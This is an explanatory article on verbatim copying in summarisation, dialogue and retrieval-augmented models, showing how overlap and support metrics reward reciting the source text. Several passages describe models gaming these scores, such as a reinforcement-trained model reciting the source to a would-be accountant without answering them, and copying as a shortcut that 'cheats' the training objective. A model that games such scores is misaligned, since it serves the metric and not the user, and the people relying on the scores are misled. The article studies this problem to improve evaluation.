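# Verbatim copying and overlap optimisation in text generation models

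## Source texts, overlap metrics and copying

Many text generation models answer from a supplied text, such as a news article to summarise, an encyclopaedia sentence to use in a conversation, or a handful of search results. Verbatim copying means repeating long runs of that text word for word in the answer. Developers often train or score these models by counting the words their output shares with the supplied text, or by estimating how much of the output the text supports. A copied passage scores well on both measures, whether or not it suits the person who asked.

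Du and Ji (2023) give a clear example of copying in *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations*. A user writes that they aspire to be an accountant and want to know more about accounting. The model also receives a 32-word background sentence, which says that people have called accounting the "language of business" and that it measures an organisation's economic results and passes this information on to investors, creditors, managers and regulators. The model, which Du and Ji had trained by reinforcement learning, answered with the background sentence. It dropped the word "which" and a comma, making the sentence ungrammatical, and kept the other 31 words in order. The reply doesn't address becoming an accountant. The human-written answer in the data set also ignores the user's ambition and borrows wording from the background sentence, but it stops after the remark about the language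 of business.

In this exchange, the background sentence is called the source text, the human-written answer is called the reference response, and the dialogue so far, including the user's latest message, is called the conversation history.

### The tasks

Summarisation, in which a model turns a document into a shorter text, is the simplest setting. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two strategies for it. An extractive summariser copies important fragments of the document into the summary, while an abstractive one paraphrases them. The boundary is not sharp, since abstractive rewording, according to *FEQA* (2020), ranges from minor editing of a single source sentence to condensing several sentences in new words. The reference summaries were usually written for readers, not for researchers. In XSum, a data set of 226,711 BBC articles, the reference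 is the one-sentence introduction that a journalist wrote for each article.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the model receives a conversation history and a source text, and produces the next turn. Researchers collect the data by having people chat with each other. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) used two data sets, including Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one partner in each chat could consult Wikipedia. The model later takes that partner's place. Its reply has to stay with the source text and also make sense as an answer to what the user has just said. Source texts in FaithDial, the data set behind the accounting exchange, average 27 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model can recite one in full and still produce a reply of ordinary length. Those in MultiDoc2Dial, which Du and Ji also used, average 106.

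In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever, often itself a neural network, searches a large collection for passages relevant to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from the question and those passages. Search engines and assistants now answer open questions this way. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies the long-form version, in which the answer may run to several sentences; for one of its data sets, ASQA, the model gets the top five passages. Retrieval is also used in dialogue. Shuster and colleagues had their models search all of Wikipedia before each reply, whereas most earlier work on dialogue had given the model the right passage.

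In all of these tasks, the model copies words from its prompt. This differs from reproducing memorised training data, where the text comes from the model's weights and the user may never have seen it.

### When copying is right

Sometimes the user wants the exact words. A quotation has to match what the speaker said, and someone who asks how much of a medicine to take needs the exact dose and interval from the label. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, give legal clauses and the access keys in program code as further examples, because one wrong character can change what a contract means or stop a program from running.

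Models are not especially good at copying text exactly. Zhang and colleagues asked three small open models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, to reproduce contract clauses, evidence from medical papers, code snippets and random key sequences from the prompt. Only exact matches counted. The unmodified models succeeded 51.9% of the time on average, and 13.7% of the time on contracts. Some errors occurred in the middle of a passage, such as a lower-case "p" for a capital in a key. In others, the model continued past the end of the requested span or stopped too early. The contract figure probably overstates the difficulty of copying itself, because the models also had to put the clauses into a structured output format. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, the same models got between 90% and 99% of the clauses right, so much of the earlier failure may have come from choosing the clause and formatting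 the answer.

A high rate of copying is therefore not a fault in itself. Reciting a clause is correct when the user requests it, though the would-be accountant did not ask for this.

### Supported and true

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source text supports what a response says. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test for human annotators, who judge whether an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source and *s* is the statement. In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test even though the source doesn't state his age, because a reader can work it out and the test doesn't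 require shared wording. In a dialogue, annotators also need the earlier turns to interpret a reply such as "he was 25 years old", which doesn't specify who "he" is or which moment is meant.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. They expressly exempt paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. They call a hallucination intrinsic when it garbles material from the document and extrinsic when it adds material the document does not contain. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral race. One summary described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentions, which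 is an extrinsic hallucination.

It is also correct, and the journalist's own summary gave the same year. So a statement can be true without support from the source, and a supported statement can be false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where the document says the Games took place. A model that copied the document would answer "Mars", which is faithful but false, whereas "Paris" would be true but unfaithful. Pham and colleagues make the same point when they say that a copied sentence is as reliable as its source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test, and suggest that anyone who cares about it assess the quality of the source separately.

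Maynez and colleagues studied how often unsupported statements are nevertheless true by having annotators check hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. For the best of their four systems, 73.1% of summaries contained a hallucination, while 7.8% were unfaithful but judged factually correct by all three annotators. The models dated from 2020 and wrote one-sentence news summaries, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. The rates do explain why researchers at the time came to treat lack of support as a reasonable sign of error.

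Researchers have since used "hallucination" in several senses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts both nonfactual and unfaithful text as hallucination. Bang and colleagues object to combining the two. They define hallucination relative to the input and the training data, and treat accuracy about the world separately, as factuality. They also redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the word in a similar way. The useful sense for studying copying is the older, narrower one, in which a hallucination is content that the source text does not support, whether or not it is true.

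A reply's faithfulness to its source doesn't depend on its relevance to the question. The source supports every claim in the accounting reply, and the reply would be just as faithful if the user had asked about something else.

### Two ways to score a response

Asking people is the surest way to find out whether a response is good, but it is slow. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, complained that human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to know the effect of changes they made every day. They proposed collecting good human translations once, then having a program measure how close each machine translation came to them by counting the runs of words they shared. Summarisation adopted automatic scoring for the same reason, and ROUGE, a family of scores based on shared words, became the default. Kryściński and colleagues note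 that ROUGE is limited because it counts only exact matches and gives no credit for synonyms.

Overlap metrics compare a model's response with a reference response, so they reward the model for saying what a particular person said in roughly the same words. They work less well as the number of good answers grows, and they are poor at detecting invented facts. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London, which got the party, the first name and the outcome wrong. Its summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 on the simplest form of ROUGE, compared with 66.7 for a summary that got the story right.

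The alternative is to compare the response with the source text. Shuster and colleagues report both comparisons. Their F1 score measures word overlap between the model's reply and the human reply, and their Knowledge F1 measures word overlap between the model's reply and the passage the human drew on. They introduced Knowledge F1 to see whether a model was using relevant knowledge rather than just sounding conversational. Du and Ji also use one score of each type. They call similarity to the reference "accuracy" and similarity to the source "faithfulness", though both scores measure resemblance between texts.

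A support checker compares an answer with its source without counting words. It is a model that takes a source text and a sentence and estimates the probability that the text supports the sentence. In Pham and colleagues' set-up, a sentence passes if this probability reaches a fixed threshold, and an answer's score is the share of its sentences that pass. Checkers of this kind track human judgement better than word counts do. When Maynez and colleagues ranked summaries by a model's estimate of whether the document entailed them, the ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the simplest ROUGE score was 0.20. A support score also needs no reference response, so a developer can apply it to any answer to any question.

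Maynez and colleagues recognised that a system could game the entailment measure by printing the document's first sentence, which the document always entails. They therefore wanted evaluators to pair the measure with a comparison against a reference.

### How the models learn

A score used only for evaluation can mislead the people who read it, but using a score in training also changes what the model writes, in ways that depend on the training method.

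Likelihood training shows the model an input and a reference response, and adjusts the model to make each next word of the reference more probable. It never scores the model's own answers. Maynez and colleagues point out that nothing in this procedure specifically rewards faithfulness. The references can also be unfaithful. In their sample, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained something that the article did not support.

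In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Du and Ji used, trains a second network to predict the reward a partly written answer will earn. The update depends on the advantage, which is roughly how far the actual reward exceeded that prediction. PPO also limits how much any one update can change the model.

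Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If *R* is the reward of an answer, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the advantage of that answer is

(*R* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the better two get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. Every token in an answer receives the same value, including tokens in sentences that did nothing to earn it.

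Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and one is marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and the model does not need to generate new text during training. The marks can come from people or from an automatic score; Pham and colleagues mark the answer with the larger share of supported sentences as better.

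A model trained to maximise a reward can drift far from the fluent text it started with. Researchers usually limit this drift with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty reduces the training objective by an amount that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. Pham and colleagues fix it at 0.04 in their main experiments, while Du and Ji let it adapt during training. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, good or bad, and has no term for copying.

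## How n-gram overlap scores reward copying

Every overlap metric counts the words, or runs of words, that two texts share. The metrics differ in which text they compare the response with and what they divide the count by. These two choices determine how much a copied passage raises the score.

### Token F1 and knowledge F1

Call the response *y* and the comparison text *t*, and write |*y*| and |*t*| for their lengths in tokens. Let *m* be the number of tokens in *y* that have an identical partner in *t*, with no partner serving twice. If *t* contains "of" three times, a fourth "of" in the response adds nothing to *m*. Then

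precision = *m* / |*y*|

recall = *m* / |*t*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (|*y*| + |*t*|).

Precision falls when the response contains words that the comparison text lacks, and recall falls when the response leaves out words from that text. F1 is high only when both are high.

This is ordinary token F1 when *t* is the reference response and knowledge F1 when *t* is the source text. Computing knowledge F1 requires a data set that records which passage the human speaker drew on, as both data sets used by Shuster and colleagues do.

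The accounting exchange is short enough to score by hand. Ignoring case and punctuation, the source text has 32 tokens. The near-verbatim reply has 31, all from the source, so its precision is 1, its recall is 31/32 and its knowledge F1 is 62/63, or about 0.98. The human reference, "Accounting has been called the language of business", has 8 tokens, also all from the source, but its recall is only 8/32 and its knowledge F1 is 16/40, or 0.40. Another of Du and Ji's models replied, "Ah, accounting is called the language of business." Six of its eight tokens are in the source (all but "ah" and "is"), so its knowledge F1 is 12/40, or 0.30.

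The human answer scores less than half as much as the copy, and the whole difference comes from its length. In this exchange, a response made up entirely of source words has a knowledge F1 of 2|*y*| / (|*y*| + 32), which is 0.40 at 8 words, 0.67 at 16, 0.86 at 24 and 1 at 32. Shorter responses therefore score lower even when they use only the source's words. The human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia score about as low as this one. Shuster and colleagues measured an average knowledge F1 of 35.9 out of 100 between those replies and their source texts, whereas repeating the source text scores 100 by definition.

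Knowledge F1 equals 1 only if *m*, |*y*| and |*t*| are equal, which means the response contains exactly the source's words, each the same number of times. Word order doesn't matter, so a random shuffle of the source also scores 1. But a model that has learned to write fluent sentences is unlikely to produce a shuffle, so copying the source verbatim is the obvious way for it to reach the maximum.

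### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for machine translation, is built on precision. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it takes *p*ₙ, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so that an n-gram earns credit no more often than it appears in the reference. Without clipping, a reply consisting of the word "accounting" eight times would have a perfect unigram precision against the human reference. With clipping, it gets 1/8. The full score is

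BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for a response longer than the reference and exp(1 − |*r*| / |*y*|) otherwise, with |*r*| the length of the reference. Precision alone would favour a response of a few safe words, and the penalty is there to prevent that. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, but the formula also works for one response.

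Against the human reference, the accounting copy has precisions of 8/31, 7/30, 6/29 and 5/28, and a BLEU of 0.22. The short reply beginning "Ah" has precisions of 6/8, 4/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and a BLEU of 0.54. BLEU therefore penalises reciting the whole source when the reference is short. Using the source as the reference reverses the effect. The human answer is then a quarter as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty cuts its score by 95%, to 0.04, while the copy scores 0.94.

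ROUGE leans towards recall. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined ROUGE-N, for a single reference, as

ROUGE-N = (n-grams shared with the reference) / (n-grams in the reference).

This formula doesn't include the response's length. The accounting copy contains all 8 words and all 7 word pairs of the human reference, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are both 1. Its other 23 words don't lower either score. The short reply scores 6/8 on ROUGE-1 and 4/7 on ROUGE-2. Adding words to a response can never lower its recall, so a long copy is a safe choice whenever the reference might contain wording from any part of the source.

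ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order, and "the gunman kill police" shares two, although ROUGE-2 rates the two sentences equally. Dividing the length of the LCS by the length of the reference gives a recall *R*, and dividing it by the length of the response gives a precision *P*. ROUGE-L combines them as

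ROUGE-L = (1 + *β*²) *R* *P* / (*R* + *β*² *P*).

A larger *β* gives more weight to recall. At *β* = 1, the accounting copy scores 0.41 against the human reference and the short reply scores 0.75. The copy overtakes the short reply once *β* exceeds about 2.8, and its score approaches 1 as *β* grows further. Lin reports that the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation evaluations, set *β* so high that only recall counted. This did less harm than it might elsewhere because each task set an approximate summary length, such as 10 or 100 words, whereas a chatbot usually has no such limit. Because recall alone favours longer outputs, later work on summarisation often reports the F1 versions of ROUGE.

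Lin's package also includes ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit for unbroken runs of matching words. In his example, two candidates each share four words with a seven-word reference, in the same order. The first has the four words in a row, while the second scatters them among unrelated words. ROUGE-L gives both the same score. ROUGE-W, with each run counted as the square of its length, gives 0.571 to the first and 0.286 to the second. BLEU favours runs less directly, through its three- and four-word precisions, because one changed word can break several matching sequences.

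### Measuring the copying itself

The LCS can also show how much of a response follows the source. The LCS share is

LCS share = LCS(*y*, source) / |*y*|.

The accounting copy and the human reference both have a longest common subsequence (LCS) share of 1, and the short reply has 6/8. Because an LCS can have gaps, a response can have a high share with a long document without copying any phrase from it, by using common words in the order they appear in the document.

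Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, proposed two measures that handle runs explicitly. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run, starting there, that also occurs in the article, marks this run as a copied fragment, and continues after it. If there is no match, it marks the word as new. With *f* standing for a fragment and |*f*| for its length, the measures are

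coverage = (sum of |*f*|) / |*y*|

density = (sum of |*f*|²) / |*y*|.

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5.

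The accounting copy splits into "accounting" and a fragment of 30 words because the missing "which" breaks the run. Its coverage is 1 and its density is (1 + 900)/31, or about 29. The human reference splits at the same place into fragments of 1 and 7 words, so its coverage is also 1, but its density is 50/8, or 6.25. These figures count one-word fragments, as Grusky and colleagues' written definition does, but their pseudo-code skips them. Following the pseudo-code would lower the two coverages to 30/31 and 7/8 and hardly change the densities.

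Du and Ji's model also answered the accounting question before its reinforcement learning. That reply called accounting the "language of business". Its second sentence began with "It", then copied the next 17 words of the source and stopped before the list of investors and other users. The reply falls between the copy and the human reference on most of the scores.

| Response | Tokens | Knowledge F1 | Coverage | Density | Recall against reference | F1 against reference |
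|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copy | 31 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 29.1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Reply before reinforcement learning | 26 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 13.0 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Human reference | 8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short reply ("Ah, accounting is …") | 8 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Density clearly separates the first three rows, while coverage hardly does. Grusky and colleagues give another reason to use both measures. A summary that takes many single words from an article and rearranges them to state something that isn't in the article would have high coverage but low density.

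A third measure, the copy share, is coverage with a minimum fragment length:

copy share = (sum of |*f*| over fragments of at least *k* tokens) / |*y*|.

Copy share depends heavily on *k*. With *k* = 5, the accounting copy has a copy share of 0.97, the human reference 0.88 and the short reply 0.63. With *k* = 8, the accounting copy still has 0.97, but the other two have 0. Copy shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same *k*.

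Some researchers measure novelty instead of overlap. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) describes a novelty score based on the share of a summary's distinct n-grams that are absent from the source, adjusted for the summary's length relative to the reference. Before that adjustment, one of the 30 word pairs in the accounting copy is new ("accounting has"), compared with three of the seven in the short reply.

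### When reference responses borrow from the source

A score that compares a response with a human answer is highest when the two are identical, so the best-scoring response is exactly as extractive as the human's. In the accounting exchange, that response is eight words long with a density of 6.25, and it involves far less copying than reciting 31 words.

A model has to write its output without seeing the reference, but it does see the source. If people often take their wording from the source, words from the source are likely to appear in the reference. When a model copies the entire source, its unigram recall is the proportion of the reference's words that the source contains, so the score is higher when the person who wrote the reference borrowed more.

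F1 also rewards copying the whole source as a hedge, even though it penalises length. Suppose a source consists of two equally long halves with no words in common, and the human reply repeats one of them. Copying the whole source gives a recall of 1, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. Copying one half gives an F1 of 1 if it is the right half and 0 if it isn't, so it scores higher on average only if the model picks correctly more than two times in three. With *k* such parts, copying everything scores 2/(*k* + 1) and a blind guess averages 1/*k*, so copying everything always beats guessing. What the user said may well reveal which part matters, but a model that isn't good at working this out gets a higher F1 if it copies everything. Precision alone doesn't favour copying everything over guessing, since both average 1/*k*.

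On real data sets, how much copying raises an overlap score depends on the references. Shuster and colleagues tested a system that repeated the correct source text instead of writing a reply. Its F1 against the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia was 35.9. BART, the pretrained network they used, scored 39.1 when given the same text, only about three points higher. BART scored 21.0 with no source text and 22.5 when it had to retrieve its own, but these scores are not a fair comparison because the copying system was given the correct text.

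Common words such as "the" can inflate F1, so Shuster and colleagues also computed a Rare F1, which counts only words in the lower half of the cumulative frequency distribution of the human messages. Reciting still scored well, at 39.5 compared with 40.1 for BART with the right passage, because a copied sentence keeps all its names and technical terms, which are rare words.

In their other data set, CMU_DoG, which contains conversations about films, repeating the source scored just 5.21 on ordinary F1, while BART without any source scored 15.8. The source in CMU_DoG is a paragraph, whereas in Wizard of Wikipedia it is typically a sentence, and repeating the longer text lowers precision. The speakers in CMU_DoG also seem to have used the source much less. According to *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), 61.4% of the human replies in CMU_DoG contained nothing faithful to the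 source, compared with 19.7% in Wizard of Wikipedia.

Summarisation shows the same dependence. Grusky and colleagues sorted the journalist-written summaries in their news data set into extractive (copied), mixed and abstractive (paraphrased) groups. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 53.05 ROUGE-1 F1 on the extractive group, 25.15 on the mixed group and 13.69 on the abstractive group. The best model they trained on the data scored 39.11, 25.48 and 14.66, which is about 14 points below copying on the extractive group and about one point above it on the abstractive group. They conclude that ROUGE used alone is biased against abstractive systems. Scialom and colleagues raise a similar concern about good summaries that share few n-grams with the reference.

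The rule succeeds partly because of the metric and partly because news articles put the important facts first. Kryściński and colleagues had annotators mark the most important sentences in 100 articles and found that nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third. They also noted that the best summarisers of 2019 only slightly outperformed copying the first three sentences. In Grusky and colleagues' human evaluation of 60 summaries, no system beat the copied sentences. The same raters gave much lower ratings to a program that had access to the reference and strung together every fragment it shared with the article, although the program's ROUGE-1 was 88.46 on the full development set. N-gram counts do little to distinguish a readable passage from a string of fragments when both have high overlap with the reference.

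### The missing conversation history

Knowledge F1 compares the response only with the source text, not with the conversation history, so it does not penalise a response that ignores the user. If the would-be accountant had asked for a joke, or asked how accounting differs from economics, the near-verbatim reply would still have scored 0.98.

Acknowledging the user lowers a reply's score. One version of Du and Ji's model, trained only for similarity to the reference, repeated the reply from before reinforcement learning word for word, but opened with "I see, did you know that". Those six words make the reply a little more conversational, but none of them occurs in the source, so they reduce knowledge F1 from 0.86 to 0.78. A reply that related the source to the user's plans would score far lower. "As an accountant, you would measure how a business performs" has roughly the same meaning as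 the source, but shares only "an", "a" and "business" with it, which gives a knowledge F1 of 0.14.

Knowledge F1 can give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question a higher score than the right one. In an exchange that Du and Ji take from MultiDoc2Dial, a user asks whether people over 18 can drive unsupervised on a learner permit. The source begins "No matter what age you are" and then requires a supervising driver. The correct reply starts with "No", but it would start with "Yes" if the user had asked whether they needed a supervisor. Knowledge F1 scores "No" higher in both cases, because that word occurs in the source and "Yes" doesn't.

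Dziri and colleagues report that 8.5% of the human replies in a sample of Wizard of Wikipedia were faithful to the source but uncooperative given the conversation. They told the workers who edited the data to make such replies fit the dialogue while keeping them faithful. When they evaluated models, they had people rate cooperativeness separately, defining it partly as coherence with the previous turn.

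Du and Ji defined their task as producing a response that suits the conversation. Because the right test of coherence varies between tasks, they approximated coherence by similarity to the reference response. This is sensible because a human wrote the reference after reading the conversation history, so it contains some information about that history. Shuster and colleagues similarly treat F1 against the human reply as closer to conversational ability than knowledge F1, and recommend reporting both.

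The information is indirect, though, and can be lost at two points. The human may not have responded to the user. The accounting reference doesn't address the user's ambition, so a model's score against it doesn't improve when the model's reply does. The invented reply about measuring how a business performs has an F1 of 0.11 against the reference, and the near-verbatim copy has 0.41. Here the copy scores higher in both comparisons.

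The other difficulty is that a question may have many good answers, but the data set contains only one. In a conversation that Shuster and colleagues reproduce, a user asks the other speaker for their favourite Elvis Presley song. The human answered "Hounddog" and mentioned a grandfather who had heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis. A retrieval-based model answered "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly added that it came out in 1956 and reached number one in the United States. BART without retrieval answered "Love Me Do", which isn't an Elvis song, and dated it to 1999. The correct answer shares two words with the human reply ("I" and "in") and has an F1 of 0.12, while the false one shares three ("I", "my" and "in") and has an F1 of 0.19.

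Kryściński and colleagues found that people disagree about what is worth saying even when they summarise the same document. They asked annotators to summarise articles averaging 16.6 sentences and to highlight the sentences they had relied on. At least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article. This rose to 1.39 when the annotators had to answer three specific questions. Relevance is easier to define when the reader's needs are known, but a score that omits the user's message can't take those needs into account.

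### Why embedding scores also peak at a copy

Since exact matching gives no credit for synonyms, researchers often add BERTScore. Du and Ji use it to compare responses with source texts, as do Dziri and colleagues. A pretrained language network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. For each token in the response, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the source, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors as the measure of similarity. The average of these similarities is the precision. Matching each source token to its most similar response token and averaging again gives the recall, and F1 combines the two as before.

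Comparing word vectors by cosine similarity gives paraphrases more credit than counting words does. "Company" can get most of the credit for "organization", where word counting would give it none. But cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when two vectors point in the same direction. Identical texts produce identical vectors, so every token in a verbatim copy has a perfect match. A paraphrase can come close to that score but never exceed it. Leaving out a word, as the accounting reply did with "which", slightly changes the vectors of the surrounding words and lowers the score a little. Du and Ji's copying model averaged 98.79 out of 100 on FaithDial.

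BERTScore narrows the gap between a copy and a good paraphrase, but the copy still scores higher. Like knowledge F1, it compares only the response and the source text, so it does not take the user's message into account. Support checkers assess meaning more directly, but copying a sentence from the source is still a safe way to pass them.

### From the maximum to a trained model

These calculations show where each score is highest. For knowledge F1, they also show that adding a source word the response hasn't yet used always raises the score, whatever the starting response. The new word adds two to the numerator of 2*m* / (|*y*| + |*t*|) and only one to the denominator. Adding a word from outside the source always lowers the score.

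Whether training reaches the maximum score is an empirical question. Likelihood training never computes these scores, so the model can learn copying only from the references. Reinforcement learning uses them, but it can reinforce only the kinds of response that the model samples, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If the reward also includes similarity to a short reference, as Du and Ji's did, a long copy scores higher on one part of the reward and lower on the other, so the total depends on their weights.

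A reward that measures only similarity to the source does not always produce a copy. Du and Ji list "Ah, accounting is called the language of business" as the output of a model trained only on the faithfulness part of their reward, which was BERTScore against the source text. Reciting the source would have earned the maximum score, but the output used six of the source's 32 words.

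## Copying in dialogue models trained by likelihood

A model can learn to copy without being rewarded for overlap. Before Du and Ji applied reinforcement learning, their model copied 17 consecutive words of the source text in its reply to the would-be accountant. Likelihood training only teaches a model to predict the words of human replies, but models trained this way have copied far more than the people who wrote those replies.

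Most of the evidence comes from conversations that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected for *Wizard of Wikipedia*. They paired crowdworkers in 22,311 chats about 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, was curious about the topic. The other, the wizard, saw passages from Wikipedia, clicked on the most relevant sentence and wrote a reply. The researchers told wizards not to simply parrot the text. In one chat with an apprentice who was a lifeguard, the wizard chose a sentence about how some lifeguard services carry out mountain rescues or provide emergency medical care. The wizard then mentioned the mountain rescues and asked whether the apprentice did them too.

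The first models trained on these conversations drew heavily on Wikipedia. One of them selected a sentence and then wrote a reply word by word. Dinan and colleagues had people chat with it and measured the F1 overlap between its messages and the first ten sentences of the Wikipedia article on the topic. On topics that also appeared in the training data, the model scored 30.0 and human speakers scored 11.1. F1 counts scattered matching words as well as long runs, so it doesn't measure how much of the overlap was copying. People rated their conversations with the model 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for conversations with another person. Using Wikipedia still helped, since a similar model without access to it was rated 2.11.

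### Copied runs in models and people

In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven pretrained language models on Wizard of Wikipedia to predict the wizard's reply from the conversation history and the source text. They then counted the runs of words copied from the source and compared the models' replies with the human ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that share at least one 16-gram with the source, the average LCS share, and the average percentage of a reply's words that also occur in the source.

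| Replies from | Sharing a 16-gram | LCS share | Words found in source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 72.8% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| T5-large | 66.3% | 69.9% | 80.0% |
| BART-base | 70.6% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| BART-large | 54.9% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT2-large | 45.5% | 53.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.5% | 60.1% | 74.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | – | 44.1% | 60.6% |
| Humans | 6.5% | 24.5% | 47.8% |

T5-base's replies shared a 16-gram with the source about eleven times as often as human replies did. The gap is much smaller for single words, because people took almost half their words from the source but rarely took many in a row. Human replies also varied more in how much they copied. Some used hardly any source words and others used little else, while the models' replies clustered at the high end.

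Larger models did not always copy less. GPT2-XL copied more than GPT2-large, which is about half its size. LLaMA-7B, the largest of the seven, had the lowest LCS share, but this was still 1.8 times the human figure. The table omits its 16-gram rate because the published value is lower than its 32-gram rate. That is impossible, since two texts that share 32 consecutive words also share 16. The 32-gram rates of the other models look doubtful too. Yang and colleagues give 61.8% for T5-base, but the source texts in FaithDial, which come from the same conversations, average only 27 tokens. Many would be too short to contain a 32-gram, unless Yang and colleagues counted pieces of words instead of whole words.

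One of their examples illustrates these numbers. The wizard had talked about riding a train called the Royal Blue, and the user said there must have been a lot of scenery and blue skies. The source text described *Blue Skies*, a 1946 musical comedy film. The model trained by likelihood replied with "It was" and then the last 19 words of the source, including the director and all three stars, for an LCS share of 19/21, or 0.90. The human wizard also brought up the film, but introduced it with "speaking of Blue Skies" and asked whether the user had seen it. That reply has an LCS share of 5/14, or 0.36, and copies at most two words in a row.

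Yang and colleagues call this behaviour "knowledge regurgitation". To measure how common it is, they count a reply as degenerate if its LCS share is above 70%. To check this rule, they asked annotators whether each of 100 replies from a likelihood-trained model both obviously copied the source and was unnatural and incoherent in its context. The rule flagged 52 replies, and the annotators agreed about 49 of them. In this data set, replies that consisted mostly of source text were therefore nearly always poor answers to the user, but the rule would be a bad guide where users want exact wording.

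### Why copying helps a model predict human replies

Yang and colleagues blame the training objective. Likelihood training minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | history, source, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is the next token of the human reply and the sum runs over all its tokens.

Human replies share many words with the source, so the source helps the model predict the next token, most of all when the wizard has just repeated a few source words. If the human reply so far contains "a retired French professional" and the source continues with "footballer", then "footballer" is a very good guess. The model can make this guess by matching the last few words to the source and copying the next one, without using the user's question or the wizard's reason for mentioning football. Source sentences are also fluent, so continuing one seldom produces an ungrammatical reply. Yang and colleagues describe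 this copying as a shortcut that lets the model "cheat" the objective.

During training, the preceding tokens always come from the human reply. If the wizard stops copying after four words, the model is given the wizard's fifth word and has to continue from there. When the model generates a reply, the preceding tokens are its own. Each source word it copies makes the end of its reply match the source more closely, which makes the next source word more likely. Yang and colleagues call this "generation inertia". The model keeps copying until the source sentence ends or some other word becomes more likely.

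An older summarisation system provides some evidence for this feedback. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a pointer-generator network, which can either produce a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. It gives each word *w* the probability

*P*(*w*) = *p*_gen × *P*_vocab(*w*) + (1 − *p*_gen) × *A*(*w*),

where *P*_vocab(*w*) is the probability of the word under the model's vocabulary and *A*(*w*) is the attention the model gives to occurrences of *w* in the article. The network calculates the mixing weight *p*_gen afresh for each word. A low value means that it relies mostly on copying.

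See and colleagues trained the network by likelihood on news articles and their summaries. The average *p*_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training, by the end of which the model gave roughly equal weight to copying and to its vocabulary. On test articles, the average was only 0.17. See and colleagues think this is probably because the model saw the words of the human summary during training, but only its own words at test time. The model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

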